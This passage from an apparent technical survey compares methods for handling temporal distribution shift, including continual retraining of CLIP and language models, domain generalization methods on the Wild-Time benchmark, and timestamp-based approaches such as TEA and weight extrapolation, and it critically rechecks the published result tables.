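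Continuing comes this close largely because the model keeps the benefit of its earlier training. By the seventh year, the continued model has had seven updates of C, and the retrained model has had one run of 7C. Both have had the same amount of training on the same data, in a different order. Continuing therefore saves computation only if a usable model is needed in earlier years as well as in 2022.

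On the four-step Flickr benchmark, training with both the checkpoint and replay of old data gave a final model that scored 29.3% on ImageNet, about the same as retraining. The model scored 17.3% with the checkpoint but no old data, and 5.2% when trained without the checkpoint on all the data but with only one year's budget.

However, because the newest year arrives last, full replay trains on it less than retraining does. If the years were equal in size, the retrained model would use a seventh of its 7C, or one full C, on the newest year. Full replay would use only a seventh of the last C on it, because that update also covers the six earlier years. This may be why full replay does slightly worse on the current year than training on new data alone. Replaying a limited sample is a reasonable compromise, and it requires storing much less old data.

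Scores in the "later" column hardly vary between methods. Even retraining from scratch with four times the compute gains less than a point on future years. On average, a retrained model scores 13.3 points lower on later years than on its own year, though some of that may come from later pairs being harder. None of these methods prepares a model for data it hasn't seen, so a model has to be updated each year to do well on that year's images.

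### The same experiment with text

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, repeated the experiment with language models, using 114 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on each snapshot in order, with half of each month's training on older text. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one about every two years. The continued model used 440 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the seven retrained ones used 1.16 trillion in total, or 2.6 times as many. The continued and retrained models predicted pages from earlier months about equally well. The continued model did better on the current month, partly because a model retrained every two years is usually out of date.

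This comparison is less even than the one for CLIP, because the last retrained model was trained on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continued model. When Li and colleagues also limited the continued model to 220 billion tokens, it did clearly worse on older months.

More frequent updates also call for different settings. If every month got an equal share of the training, as in Garg and colleagues' full replay, the newest of 114 months would get less than 1%. Li and colleagues found that always giving the newest month half of the training was a better compromise. They also had to use a learning rate about 30 times lower for the monthly updates than for the first training run, whereas Garg and colleagues got the best results by returning to the original rate every year.

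Replay helped with questions about mathematics and with the documentation of NumPy, a programming library that dates from 1995. But it hurt performance on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, and on the documentation of PyTorch, a library released in 2016. Pages from before 2016 contain nothing about PyTorch, so replaying them leaves less training time for pages that cover it.

### Updating finished models

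Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, tested whether this works for models that companies and institutes have already released. They continued training six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on educational web pages crawled after each model's cutoff, then tested them on questions generated from daily news. Five of the six models improved on news from after the cutoff, and five improved on news from before it. No model's average accuracy on thirteen general benchmarks changed by more than a percentage point.

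Öncel and colleagues had not deliberately added old data. But only 30% to 40% of the addresses in a new crawl are new, and the rest are pages the crawler has visited before. A new crawl therefore already includes replay, which they think is the main reason the models forgot so little.

The averages combine gains and losses. On true-or-false questions about news from after the cutoff, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model corrected 25.3% of its answers and changed 13.1% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 12.2 points. Its net gain was larger on questions from before the cutoff, at 16.7 points, so much of the improvement on this format can't come from knowledge of recent events. It may come from more training on good text. Training the same models further on an equal amount of text from before the cutoff would show how much of the improvement does.

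Thomas and colleagues measured what a model loses by not updating. They trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of web text. For a model from year s and a test on year t, they calculated

excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where L is the error in predicting the text. Like Iovine and colleagues' ratio, this allows for differences in difficulty between years. The excess loss grew steadily with the distance between the years, and it was larger when an old model faced new text than when a new model faced old text. New pages still discuss old events, but old pages can't discuss new ones.

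Test data go out of date too. Thomas and colleagues evaluated 19 open models on 12 dated datasets, including Wild-Time's arXiv titles, and tried to predict each model's score in the following year. Predictions based only on the latest year's score had errors about a third smaller than those based on the average of all past years. Someone deciding whether a model needs updating needs recent test examples as well as recent training data.

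## Do methods built for domain shift help with drift over time?

Updating a model every year takes new data and often new labels. Domain generalization is meant to avoid this by training the model only once. Yao and colleagues tested five such methods on Wild-Time, along with ERM and seven other methods. None beat ERM consistently, and some scored as much as 10 points lower. Two groups repeated parts of the comparison in 2025 and got mostly the same results, except on the school portraits.

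### What each method adds to ordinary training

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, penalizes a network when its internal features are distributed differently in different domains. Suppose the network turns each input into d numbers. C₁ and C₂ are the covariance matrices of those numbers in two domains, and they record how much each feature varies and which features vary together. *Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Domain Adaptation Techniques for Image Recognition* (2021) gives the loss as

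L_CORAL = ‖C₁ − C₂‖² / (4d²)

total loss = classification loss + λ · L_CORAL

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Wild-Time's version also compares the means, and it adds up the penalty over all pairs of training domains. *Deep CORAL* (2016), which introduced the method for neural networks, used it for adaptation, with unlabelled data from the target domain. Wild-Time offers no data from the later years, so CORAL can only make the training years resemble one another.

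Invariant risk minimization (IRM), from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), does use the labels. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which computes features, and a classifier w on top. R_e is the average loss in domain e. In the definition that *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) restates, the pair is invariant if the same w is the best possible classifier for Φ in every training domain:

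minimize Σ R_e(w∘Φ), summed over the domains e, such that w minimizes R_e(w′∘Φ) over all classifiers w′, for every e

This is a minimization with further minimizations inside it, and it is generally infeasible to solve directly. Researchers therefore use an approximation called IRMv1. It multiplies the model's output f by a number w and penalizes the slope of the loss at w = 1:

minimize Σ [R_e(f) + λ · (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²]

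If scaling the outputs up or down would lower the loss in some domain, the classifier is not the best one for that domain, and the penalty is positive. IRM comes with a theorem that a predictor invariant in the training domains stays invariant in all others. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the theorem requires linear models, sufficiently diverse training domains and certain assumptions about how the data arise. Wild-Time's networks are not linear, so the theorem does not cover them.

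GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the loss in the worst domain instead of the average:

minimize over θ the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, L_G(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and L_g for the average loss in domain g. A large network can fit all its training data almost perfectly, which leaves no worst domain to improve. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that GroupDRO then fails without stronger regularization or early stopping. With these, accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 points on three tasks, but the groups in those tests were known in advance. GroupDRO protects a model against any mixture of its training domains, since no mixture can have a higher loss than the worst domain in it, but a later year is usually not a mixture of earlier ones.

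The other two methods change the training examples. Mixup blends two random examples and their labels in the same proportion m:

x = m·x₁ + (1 − m)·x₂

y = m·y₁ + (1 − m)·y₂

LISA blends only examples with the same label. A blend of a girl's portrait from 1940 with one from 1965 is still labelled female, but its hairstyle belongs to neither year. This is meant to stop the model from relying on hairstyles. The version of LISA that Yao and colleagues used pairs examples without regard to their dates, so neither LISA nor mixup uses time. On text and hospital records, LISA blends the network's internal features instead of the inputs.

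### Turning years into domains

CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO need domain labels, which a stream of dated examples doesn't have. Yao and colleagues therefore treat each window of L consecutive training periods as a domain, so T training periods give T − L + 1 overlapping domains. With T = 7 and L = 3, the windows cover periods 1–3, 2–4, 3–5, 4–6 and 5–7, which makes five domains, although they count four in the caption to their illustration of this example. They add "-T" to the names of the methods that use these windows.

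Overlapping windows reduce the weight of the newest period, which is probably the most like the future. Yao and colleagues do not discuss this side effect. In the example, period 4 is in three windows but period 7, the newest, is in only one. Each window supplies the same number of training examples, so if all the periods are equally large, period 7 supplies 1/15 of the examples, or 7%, compared with 14% under ERM.

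The effect is larger when later years have more data. In FMoW-Time, 28% of the training images come from 2012. The formula gives nine windows of three years, which would reduce that share to 4%. Yao and colleagues list only three windows in their settings. If the last one covers 2010 to 2012, the share would still fall to about 12%. Among the tasks with yearly data, their listed number of windows matches the formula only on HuffPost. When one of these methods does worse than ERM, the reason may be this sampling rather than invariance.

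Three ablations tested the windows, each on later-period accuracy.

- Yao and colleagues compared the windowed methods with the original versions. Windows helped in 13 of 18 combinations of method and task, by 0.7 points on average over all 18. Most of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.
- They shortened the windows on two tasks. On Yearbook, all three methods got worse, and GroupDRO-T lost about 4 points. On FMoW-Time, all three got better, and IRM-T gained 3.5. The text nevertheless reports that shorter windows marginally hurt performance.
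- They replaced overlapping windows with separate ones. On FMoW-Time, this raised GroupDRO-T by 4.8 points and IRM-T by 4.7. On the other five tasks, overlapping windows did better in 14 of 15 cases.

The FMoW-Time results fit the sampling explanation, because shorter or separate windows give the last years more weight. They also show that a gain or loss of several points can depend on how the years are divided into windows.

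### When it helps to ignore what changes

An invented example shows when invariance should help. A model must predict one of two equally common labels, and it can use only one of two features. The stable feature agrees with the label 70% of the time in every period. The drifting feature agrees with the label 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time in the four training periods, and its agreement keeps falling by 10 points per period after that.

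On the pooled training data, the drifting feature is right 75% of the time and the stable feature 70%, so ERM chooses the drifting feature. Its accuracy then falls to 50% in period 5 and 40% in period 6. IRM's definition excludes the drifting feature because the best weight on it changes between periods. If features and labels are +1 or −1 and the loss is squared error, the best weight on a feature that agrees with the label with probability p is 2p − 1. For the drifting feature, this is 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in the four training periods, while for the stable feature it is always 0.4. GroupDRO also chooses the stable feature, which is right 70% of the time in its worst period, compared with 60% for the drifting feature. A model trained only on the latest training period chooses the stable feature too.

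Now reverse the drift, so that the second feature rises from 60% to 90% and then to 100%.

| Rule | Choice if the feature falls | Accuracy in period 5 | Choice if it rises | Accuracy in period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on pooled data | Drifting | 50 | Drifting | 100 |
| IRM | Stable | 70 | Stable | 70 |
| GroupDRO | Stable | 70 | Stable | 70 |
| Latest period only | Stable | 70 | Drifting | 100 |

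ERM, IRM and GroupDRO make the same choice in both cases because reversing the order of the periods does not change their losses. When the periods are years, these methods therefore ignore the information that distinguishes a fading feature from an emerging one. Training on the latest period uses the order and makes the right choice in both cases.

CORAL would not help in either case if its penalty were applied to each feature separately. The drifting feature is +1 for half the examples in every period, so its mean and variance never change. Only its relation to the label changes, and CORAL's penalty does not use labels.

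Longer windows also average out more of the drift. With L = 2, the falling feature agrees 85%, 75% and 65% of the time in the three windows, and GroupDRO still doesn't use it. With L = 3, it agrees 80% and 70% of the time in the two windows, and the lower figure ties with the stable feature. With L = 4, there is only one window, so GroupDRO is the same as ERM.

Real networks combine thousands of features, and a feature that was stable in the past, such as ICD-9 diagnosis codes, may not stay stable. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an invariance may hold only within a certain period.

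### Thirteen methods on six tasks

Four of Wild-Time's other methods are incremental. Fine-tuning trains on each period in turn, and the other three add some protection against forgetting:

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)², where θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the earlier periods and Fᵢ estimates how much the model's earlier predictions depend on it.
- Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses a similar penalty, but it estimates the importance of each weight during training, from how much changes in that weight have lowered the loss.
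- A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) keeps 1,000 old examples. If an update would raise the average loss on them, it removes the part of the update that conflicts with them.

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) trains a model as usual, then averages its weights from several points late in the run, which adds almost no computation. SimCLR and SwAV first learn image features without labels.

The table gives average accuracy on the later periods, or AUC for mortality, in percent.

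| Method | Yearbook | FMoW-Time | Readmission | Mortality | HuffPost | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.5 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 45.9 |
| CORAL-T | 77.5 | 49.4 | 57.3 | 78.0 | 70.1 | 42.3 |
| IRM-T | 80.5 | 45.0 | 56.5 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 35.8 |
| GroupDRO-T | 77.1 | 43.9 | 56.1 | 76.9 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| mixup | 76.7 | 53.7 | 58.8 | 73.7 | 71.2 | 45.1 |
| LISA | 83.7 | 52.3 | 56.9 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 47.8 |
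| Fine-tuning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 50.3 |
| EWC | 80.1 | 44.0 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 |
| SI | 78.7 | 44.3 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 70.5 | 50.2 |
| A-GEM | 81.0 | 44.1 | 64.0 | 61.8 | 70.2 | 50.3 |
| SWA | 84.3 | 54.1 | 59.1 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 44.4 |
| SimCLR | 78.6 | 44.8 | – | – | – | – |
| SwaV | 78.4 | 44.9 | – | – | – | – |

Averaged over the six tasks, only LISA is ahead of ERM, by half a point.

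Mortality is the only task on which all five domain generalization methods beat ERM. CORAL-T has the highest score, but its 5.1-point lead over ERM is within the variation between runs. In the worst later block, CORAL-T scores 64.8, below ERM's 65.8. Guo and colleagues also found no reliable gain from such methods on the same hospital's records.

The losses on arXiv are much better established, since the standard deviations there are about a point or less. IRM-T is 10.2 points below ERM, GroupDRO-T 6.9 and CORAL-T 3.6. All three also drop more than ERM from the training years to the later ones, by 10 to 11 points compared with 7.8. Label shift is a likely reason. As machine learning grows, the best guess for an ambiguous title changes, so no single classifier based on the words of the title is best in every period. IRM still penalizes the network for using those words. CORAL has a similar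 problem, because the distribution of features that separate the categories well must change when the mix of categories changes.

The four incremental methods gain more than 4 points on arXiv. They score within 0.2 points of one another, so protection against forgetting adds nothing, and the gain must come from training on the latest years last. On FMoW-Time, the same four methods score about 10 points below ERM, largely because they are worse at classifying satellite images from any year. IRM-T loses only 1.6 points between the two periods there, less than half of ERM's loss, but this is of little value because it starts from 46.6%, compared with 58.1% for ERM.

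SWA has the highest accuracy on Yearbook at 84.3%, 4.8 points above ERM. The standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so this is weak evidence that SWA is better. On HuffPost, all methods score within 2 points of one another. On readmission, EWC scores 5 points above ERM, but scores on that task may depend heavily on a model's default label.

SimCLR and SwaV had an extra disadvantage because they got the same total number of updates as ERM but used some of them to learn features without labels. On Yearbook, only 300 of their 3,000 updates used labels, so the comparison shows little about what these methods could do with more updates.

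### Where the summary and the table disagree

Yao and colleagues write that incremental methods do worse than invariant ones on every task except Yearbook, and they take this as a sign of the power of invariance. But in the table, all four incremental methods beat all five invariant ones on arXiv and readmission (Yao and colleagues count mixup and LISA as invariant). Just before making the claim, they even write that incremental training improves results on these two tasks. The two groups overlap on HuffPost and FMoW-Time. Mortality, which has the noisiest scores, is the only task where every incremental method does worse than every invariant one.

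Yao and colleagues' results under Eval-Stream do not support the claim either. They report that invariant methods do better there in more cases, but the exceptions, FMoW-Time, HuffPost and arXiv, are half of the tasks. The invariant methods could also keep all past data, while the incremental ones had little or no access to it. Their appendix gives a better explanation of the weak incremental results, which is that most of these methods aim to preserve accuracy on old data, whereas Wild-Time tests accuracy on new data.

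The appendix also repeats the comparison using 30% of each period's data for training, and states that ERM still outperforms both groups. But mixup beats ERM by 3 points on FMoW-Time, and all four incremental methods beat it on arXiv and readmission. On HuffPost, every method scores between 11% and 16%, close to the accuracy of random guessing among 11 categories. About 12,000 headlines should be enough for DistilBERT to do far better, so those runs probably went wrong.

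The main conclusion, that no method is consistently more robust than ERM, does agree with the table.

### Two re-tests from 2025

In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho retrained models after every period and tested them on the following three to ten years. Their empirical risk minimization (ERM) method trains on all data up to that point, and the method they call "latest model" is fine-tuning.

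| Method | Yearbook | HuffPost | arXiv | FMoW-Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.1 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 32.8 |
| GroupDRO | 86.4 | 67.6 | 40.6 | 30.8 |
| IRM | 90.2 | 68.3 | 39.4 | 30.5 |
| CORAL | 88.6 | 68.7 | 41.7 | 31.8 |
| EWC | 92.8 | 70.1 | 43.2 | 18.0 |
| Latest model | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |

ERM beats GroupDRO, IRM and CORAL on all four datasets. However, IRM's scores on Yearbook and arXiv are identical to A-GEM's, including the standard deviations, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error. The latest model beats ERM on three datasets, but only the gain on arXiv is large.

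In *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, Liu, Miller and colleagues used a single time split and trained for much longer. DiWA, one of their comparison methods, averages the weights of several trained models. The table gives average accuracy on the later periods.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | CORAL | mixup | LISA | DiWA | Incremental ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
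| Yearbook | 88.5 | 94.5 | 91.8 | 91.1 | 93.0 | 95.4 | 94.7 |
| FMoW-Time | 59.8 | 54.9 | 51.4 | 57.7 | 55.5 | 60.8 | 54.0 |
| HuffPost | 71.5 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 71.2 | 70.2 | 71.5 | 72.0 |
| arXiv | 52.4 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| CLEAR-10 | 81.2 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 70.9 | 81.2 | 75.8 |
| CLEAR-100 | 63.2 | 56.8 | 60.5 | 62.4 | 52.8 | 64.7 | 55.7 |

IRM and CORAL do worse than ERM on five of the six datasets, often by 4 points or more. They also do worse on a seventh, in which digits rotate a little further in each period, with ERM scoring 92.1%, IRM 85.1% and CORAL 79.1%. So gradual, regular drift is not enough to make invariance useful.

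Yearbook is the exception. IRM gains 6 points over ERM, and incremental training gains about as much. The falling feature in the invented example produced the same pattern, with both IRM and training on the latest period beating pooled training. Portraits from 1930 to 1993 contain cues, such as short hair on boys, that were once very reliable and later became less so. But every other method in the table also beats ERM on Yearbook, including mixup, which doesn't use dates. Liu and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between runs, so the ERM score could be unusually low, but Xie and colleagues also got about 88% from ERM with their own division of the years. With Wild-Time's earlier cutoff between training and test years, IRM shows no clear gain.

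The results in the arXiv row suggest that Wild-Time's clearest success for incremental training depended on short training runs. Wild-Time's ERM had used only about 38% of the training titles when training stopped. When Liu and colleagues trained for five passes over all the titles, ERM and incremental ERM tied at 52.4%. Madaan and colleagues found a large advantage for the latest model, but they also used short training runs. If a model can be trained for only a few thousand updates, it seems best to use them on recent titles, but the advantage of doing so disappears with enough training.

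Incremental training loses 5 points or more on FMoW-Time and both versions of CLEAR. Those datasets have little data in some or all periods, and the networks used for CLEAR were not pretrained.

DiWA has the best record of the methods here. It is never more than 0.1 points below ERM, but its largest gain outside Yearbook is 1.5 points. DiWA averages weights, which helps with many kinds of new data, so a small gain on later years does not show that DiWA corrects for drift in particular. SWAD, a related method that averages weights within a single run, gains 6.5 points on Yearbook but loses 13 on CLEAR-10 and 17 on CLEAR-100.

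*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* takes the networks that Wild-Time's methods produced on Yearbook and fine-tunes them with different weights on different years. Accuracy rises for most of the methods and stays about the same for GroupDRO and SwaV. Reweighting the years should have helped little if the methods had already removed the effect of drift.

### Does tuning on past data explain the failures?

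One defence of the invariant methods is that the benchmark tunes them badly. Wild-Time chooses settings by accuracy on held-out examples from the training years, which favours whatever worked in those years. In the invented example, the drifting feature is 75% accurate on held-out data from the four training periods, while the stable feature is 70% accurate. Someone tuning the strength of IRM's penalty on that data would set it to zero, even when the drifting feature is about to fail. ERM has no such setting, so tuning this way mainly hurts the methods that are meant to be robust.

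This defence can explain why a method gains nothing, but not why it loses 10 points. With a penalty of zero, IRM is ordinary training on examples drawn from the windows. On held-out arXiv titles from the training years, IRM-T scored 46.3% and ERM 53.8%. Careful tuning on those titles should have lowered the penalty until most of this gap closed, unless the sampling caused it. Yao and colleagues write that they tuned every method by grid search, yet they list an IRM penalty of 1.0 for every task and a CORAL penalty of 0.9 for most, which look like default values. Madaan and colleagues used the same two values on all their datasets, so their re-test doesn't show how the methods do with other penalties.

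Tuning on the test years would not be a fair solution. Madaan and colleagues call it methodologically unsound, because someone who deploys a model in 2016 has no labelled data from 2017. Wild-Time did this to a small extent, in favour of the invariant methods, since Yao and colleagues justify overlapping windows on the grounds that they gave better results on later data.

A fairer option is to hold out the last training period. In the invented example, this means training on periods 1 to 3 and comparing the features on period 4. The falling feature scores 60% there and the rising one 90%, compared with 70% for the stable feature, so this comparison leads to the right choice in both cases without any future data. It would fail if the drift changed direction right after period 4. Madaan and colleagues tuned their own methods in roughly this way, but not IRM, CORAL or GroupDRO. When Guo and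 colleagues tuned such methods this way, the methods performed about as well as ordinary training.

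## Do methods that use the timestamps do better?

Temporal domain generalization methods use the order or dates of the training periods to prepare a model for later ones. Unlike the invariant methods, they can in principle distinguish a fading cue from an emerging one. The best of them beat ordinary training by a few points on several benchmarks, but part of the gain comes from favouring recent data or averaging several models, neither of which requires forecasting.

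### From a time input to predicted weights

Gradient interpolation (GI), which Nasery and colleagues proposed in 2021, gives the network the date t as an extra input, so its prediction is F(x, t). Training adds a second term to the usual loss:

loss = ℓ(F(x, t), y) + λ · ℓ(F(x, t − δ) + δ · ∂F(x, t − δ)/∂t, y)

The second term starts from the prediction at a nearby date, t − δ, and extends it to t in a straight line. If the network's predictions bend sharply over time, the straight-line estimate is off and the loss rises. To classify a later portrait, the network takes the portrait's actual year as input.

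LSSAE, a latent sequence model from 2022, describes each example with a few hidden variables. One represents what stays constant about a category, and the others represent changes in the inputs and in how the inputs relate to the labels. Recurrent networks learn how the changing variables shift from one period to the next and predict their values in future periods.

DRAIN uses a recurrent network to predict all the weights of a classifier for each period in turn. The network is trained on how well each classifier does on its own period, and running it one step past the last training period gives a classifier for the next. The difficulty is the network's size, since it needs many parameters for every weight it outputs. In an experiment in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, DRAIN needed 115.6 million trainable parameters to predict 225,026 weights.

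Koodos, a continuous-time method from 2024, compresses a model's weights into a short list of numbers, learns an equation for how the list changes over time, and converts the list back into weights for any date. It therefore does not need evenly spaced periods.

Time vectors, which Nylund, Gururangan and Smith introduced in 2024, apply arithmetic to the weights of language models. A time vector is the difference between a model fine-tuned on text from one period and the original model. Suppose someone has labelled news summaries from 2012 but only plain text from 2016. They can estimate a summarization model for 2016 as

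θ(summaries, 2016) ≈ θ(summaries, 2012) + [θ(text, 2016) − θ(text, 2012)]

with adjustable multipliers on the terms. This needs unlabelled text from the target period, as gradual self-training does with portraits.

Without any data from the target period, a method has to rely on the assumption that change is smooth and will continue as before. That assumption fails when a hospital adopts a new code book or a fashion reverses.

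### Averaging models from past periods

Two papers from September 2025 reach opposite conclusions about whether such methods work. The favourable one, *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, proposes a method called TEA:

1. Train a base network on all the training periods together, as in ERM.
2. Fine-tune it on the latest period, then on the one before, and so on back to the earliest. Synaptic intelligence (SI) keeps the changes small. The average of five snapshots from each period's training is that period's "expert".
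3. Subtract the base network's weights from each expert's. Reduce each difference to at most ten numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which the experts vary.
4. Treat each of these numbers as a time series, and forecast its future value with ARIMA, a standard statistical model.
5. Measure the distance dᵢ from each expert to the forecast point, and average the experts' weights, with more weight on the closer ones.

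The share of expert i in the average is

αᵢ = (d_max − dᵢ)^r / Σⱼ (d_max − dⱼ)^r

where d_max is the largest distance and r sets how strongly the average favours close experts. If four experts are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 5, then r = 5 gives them shares of 79%, 19%, 2% and 0%. With r = 0.5 the shares are 39%, 34%, 27% and 0%.

The forecast only sets these shares. The final network is always a mixture of past experts, so TEA does not extrapolate the weights themselves.

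On some datasets the forecast uses very little data. HuffPost has four training years, and the ARIMA model uses year-to-year changes, so it has three values per series. Its four experts can also differ from the base network in at most four directions, so a limit of ten numbers discards nothing.

Liu and colleagues tested TEA on seven datasets, each split once by time. The table shows average percent accuracy on the later periods.

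| Dataset | Training and test periods | ERM | GI | LSSAE | TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 16 and 5 | 88.5 | 96.4 | 92.1 | 96.0 |
| Rotated digits | 6 and 3 | 92.1 | 91.0 | 90.4 | 94.5 |
| FMoW-Time | 13 and 3 | 59.8 | 50.8 | 48.7 | 62.5 |
| CLEAR-10 | 5 and 5 | 81.2 | 71.3 | 55.7 | 83.2 |
| CLEAR-100 | 5 and 5 | 63.2 | 51.1 | 39.4 | 67.0 |
| HuffPost | 4 and 3 | 71.5 | 66.3 | – | 72.1 |
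| arXiv | 9 and 7 | 52.4 | 49.2 | – | 55.2 |

TEA beats ERM on all seven datasets, by 0.6 to 7.5 points. GI beats TEA on Yearbook, although Liu and colleagues write that TEA beats every other method. The improvement of up to 69% that they report over earlier methods is relative to LSSAE on CLEAR-100, where LSSAE scores 39.4% and ERM scores 63.2%.

GI and LSSAE do worse than ERM on every dataset except Yearbook. This is not a fair test of GI, because on the five larger datasets Liu and colleagues skipped full fine-tuning, which would have taken 400 GPU-hours per pass through the data, and applied GI only to the final layer. They did run LSSAE in full.

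They also tested methods that receive the periods one at a time. On Yearbook, DRAIN scored 94.7%, the same as plain incremental training. EvoS and W-Diff, which adjust only the final layer for the future, scored 95.5% and 95.0%. Compared with ordinary training, W-Diff took 81 times as long, averaged over the datasets, and TEA took about a third longer.

### How much of the gain needs the order of time

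TEA combines several changes to ordinary training, only some of which use dates. Liu and colleagues also report results for its parts. DiWA, which averages several trained models without using dates, is another comparison.

| Model | Yearbook | FMoW-Time | HuffPost | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.5 | 59.8 | 71.5 | 52.4 |
| DiWA | 95.4 | 60.8 | 71.5 | 52.8 |
| Expert for the latest period alone | 95.4 | 60.5 | 71.3 | 54.6 |
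| Equal average of all experts | 95.4 | 60.5 | 71.4 | 53.8 |
| TEA with the periods shuffled | 95.5 | 60.9 | – | – |
| TEA | 96.0 | 62.5 | 72.1 | 55.2 |

On Yearbook, TEA gains 7.5 points over ERM, and it still gains 7.0 when the training periods are in random order. About half a point, or 6% of the gain, depends on the correct order, and that difference could be noise. The other methods in the comparison also beat ERM on this split, by 2.7 to 7.9 points.

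The order of the years matters more on FMoW-Time. TEA gains 2.7 points there when the years are in order and 1.1 when they are shuffled, so about 60% of the gain depends on the order.

The text datasets have no shuffled run, but DiWA, which averages without using dates, offers a rough comparison. On arXiv, DiWA gains 0.4 points and TEA gains 2.9, so dates may account for most of TEA's gain. However, the expert for the latest year alone gains 2.2 points, so most of the benefit could come from finishing the training on the newest titles, without any forecast. On HuffPost, TEA gains only 0.6 points, and neither DiWA nor the latest expert improves on ERM.

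Liu and colleagues also reversed the experts' shares, giving the largest to the experts that should have had the smallest. Accuracy fell to 83.0% on Yearbook and 50.1% on arXiv, below ERM on both. The shares therefore matter, but this does not show that choosing them requires the forecast. A fixed rule, such as halving an expert's share for every period of age, might do as well, but Liu and colleagues did not test one.

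Recency is probably not the whole explanation on the satellite images, because adding experts for older years raised TEA's score. TEA scored 60.9% with experts for only the latest quarter of the years, 61.7% with the latest half, and 62.5% with all of them.

### Extending the path of the weights

The unfavourable paper is *Temporal Generalization*, in which Madaan, Chopra and Cho tested simpler ways to estimate a future model. They fine-tuned one network on each period in turn and saved its weights θ_t after each one. They then compared the latest model with three alternatives:

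- the average of all the saved models
- a downscaled model αθ_t, with every weight multiplied by the same number between 0 and 1
- a Taylor extrapolation, which continues the most recent change in the weights

For periods one step apart, the extrapolated weights are

θ_future = θ_t + α(θ_t − θ_{t−1})

If a weight rose from 0.5 last year to 0.6 this year, the prediction is 0.7 with α = 1 and 0.65 with α = 0.5. With α = −0.5, the result is 0.55, the average of the two past values.

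To choose α without future data, they built candidate models for the current period from earlier weights, tested them on held-out current data, and used the best α for the periods ahead. They then tested each model on as many later years as Wild-Time's Eval-Stream does, for example ten on Yearbook.

| Method | Yearbook | HuffPost | arXiv | FMoW-Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
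| Average of all saved models | 87.3 | 68.8 | 41.1 | 28.6 |
| Taylor extrapolation | 81.8 | 66.3 | 40.7 | 12.5 |

Both alternatives in the table do worse than the latest model on all four datasets. At least one figure for extrapolation on FMoW-Time must be wrong, because the worst-case accuracy in the same table is higher than the average, at 14.7%. Downscaling made no practical difference on these datasets because the best α was 1, which leaves the model unchanged.

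On news articles, downscaling helped slightly. Madaan, Chopra and Cho tested T5-small, a language model with 70 million parameters, on summaries from the following two years. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The latest model scored 7.58, the downscaled one 7.56 and the extrapolated one 9.27. In the second year alone, downscaling lowered perplexity from 7.66 to 7.59. They suggest that downscaling works because the weights grow with each round of fine-tuning and make the model overconfident.

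They then chose α for each month of the summarization task using data from the future, which gave extrapolation an unfair advantage. The best α fluctuated from month to month, so one month's best value is a poor guide to the next month's. The best α was also often below 1 or negative. A value between 0 and 1 still extrapolates, but less far, so only the negative values are direct evidence against continuing the trend.

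The values are probably negative because the difference between two months' weights contains random variation from training as well as drift. Going partway back towards the previous month averages the two models and cancels some of that variation, while extrapolation amplifies it.

A second problem is that different weights can produce identical predictions. Swapping two hidden units in a network, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output. Madaan, Chopra and Cho illustrated this with artificial data whose true coefficients followed a smooth cubic curve. Extrapolating the weights worked well for linear regression, where only one set of weights fits the data, but much less well for a small neural network, even though the underlying change was just as regular.

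Fine-tuning from the previous period's weights keeps successive models close together, and it helped every method tested on language modelling. When the weights are projected onto two dimensions, the models follow a smooth path through time. Extrapolating the weights still did worse than using the latest model, so a smooth path in two dimensions is not enough to predict millions of weights.

### Why the two papers disagree

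The two papers test different things. Madaan, Chopra and Cho did not run TEA, GI or DRAIN. Their negative result on extrapolation does not apply to TEA, because TEA's final network is a weighted average of past experts, which is interpolation in their terms.

Their own average did badly, but it combines very different models. One is the network after its first period of training, which has trained on little data (fewer than 2,000 images on FMoW-Time) but still affects every later prediction. TEA's experts all start from a network that has already trained on every period, and they stay close to it, so averaging them is much less likely to make predictions worse.

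The papers also use different baselines. Liu and colleagues mainly compare TEA with ERM, while Madaan, Chopra and Cho compare everything with the latest model. The nearest equivalent in Liu and colleagues' results is the expert for the latest period. TEA beats ERM by 7.5 points on Yearbook and 2.9 on arXiv, but it beats that expert by only 0.5 and 0.7. Its gain over the expert is 0.8 points on HuffPost and 2.0 on FMoW-Time.

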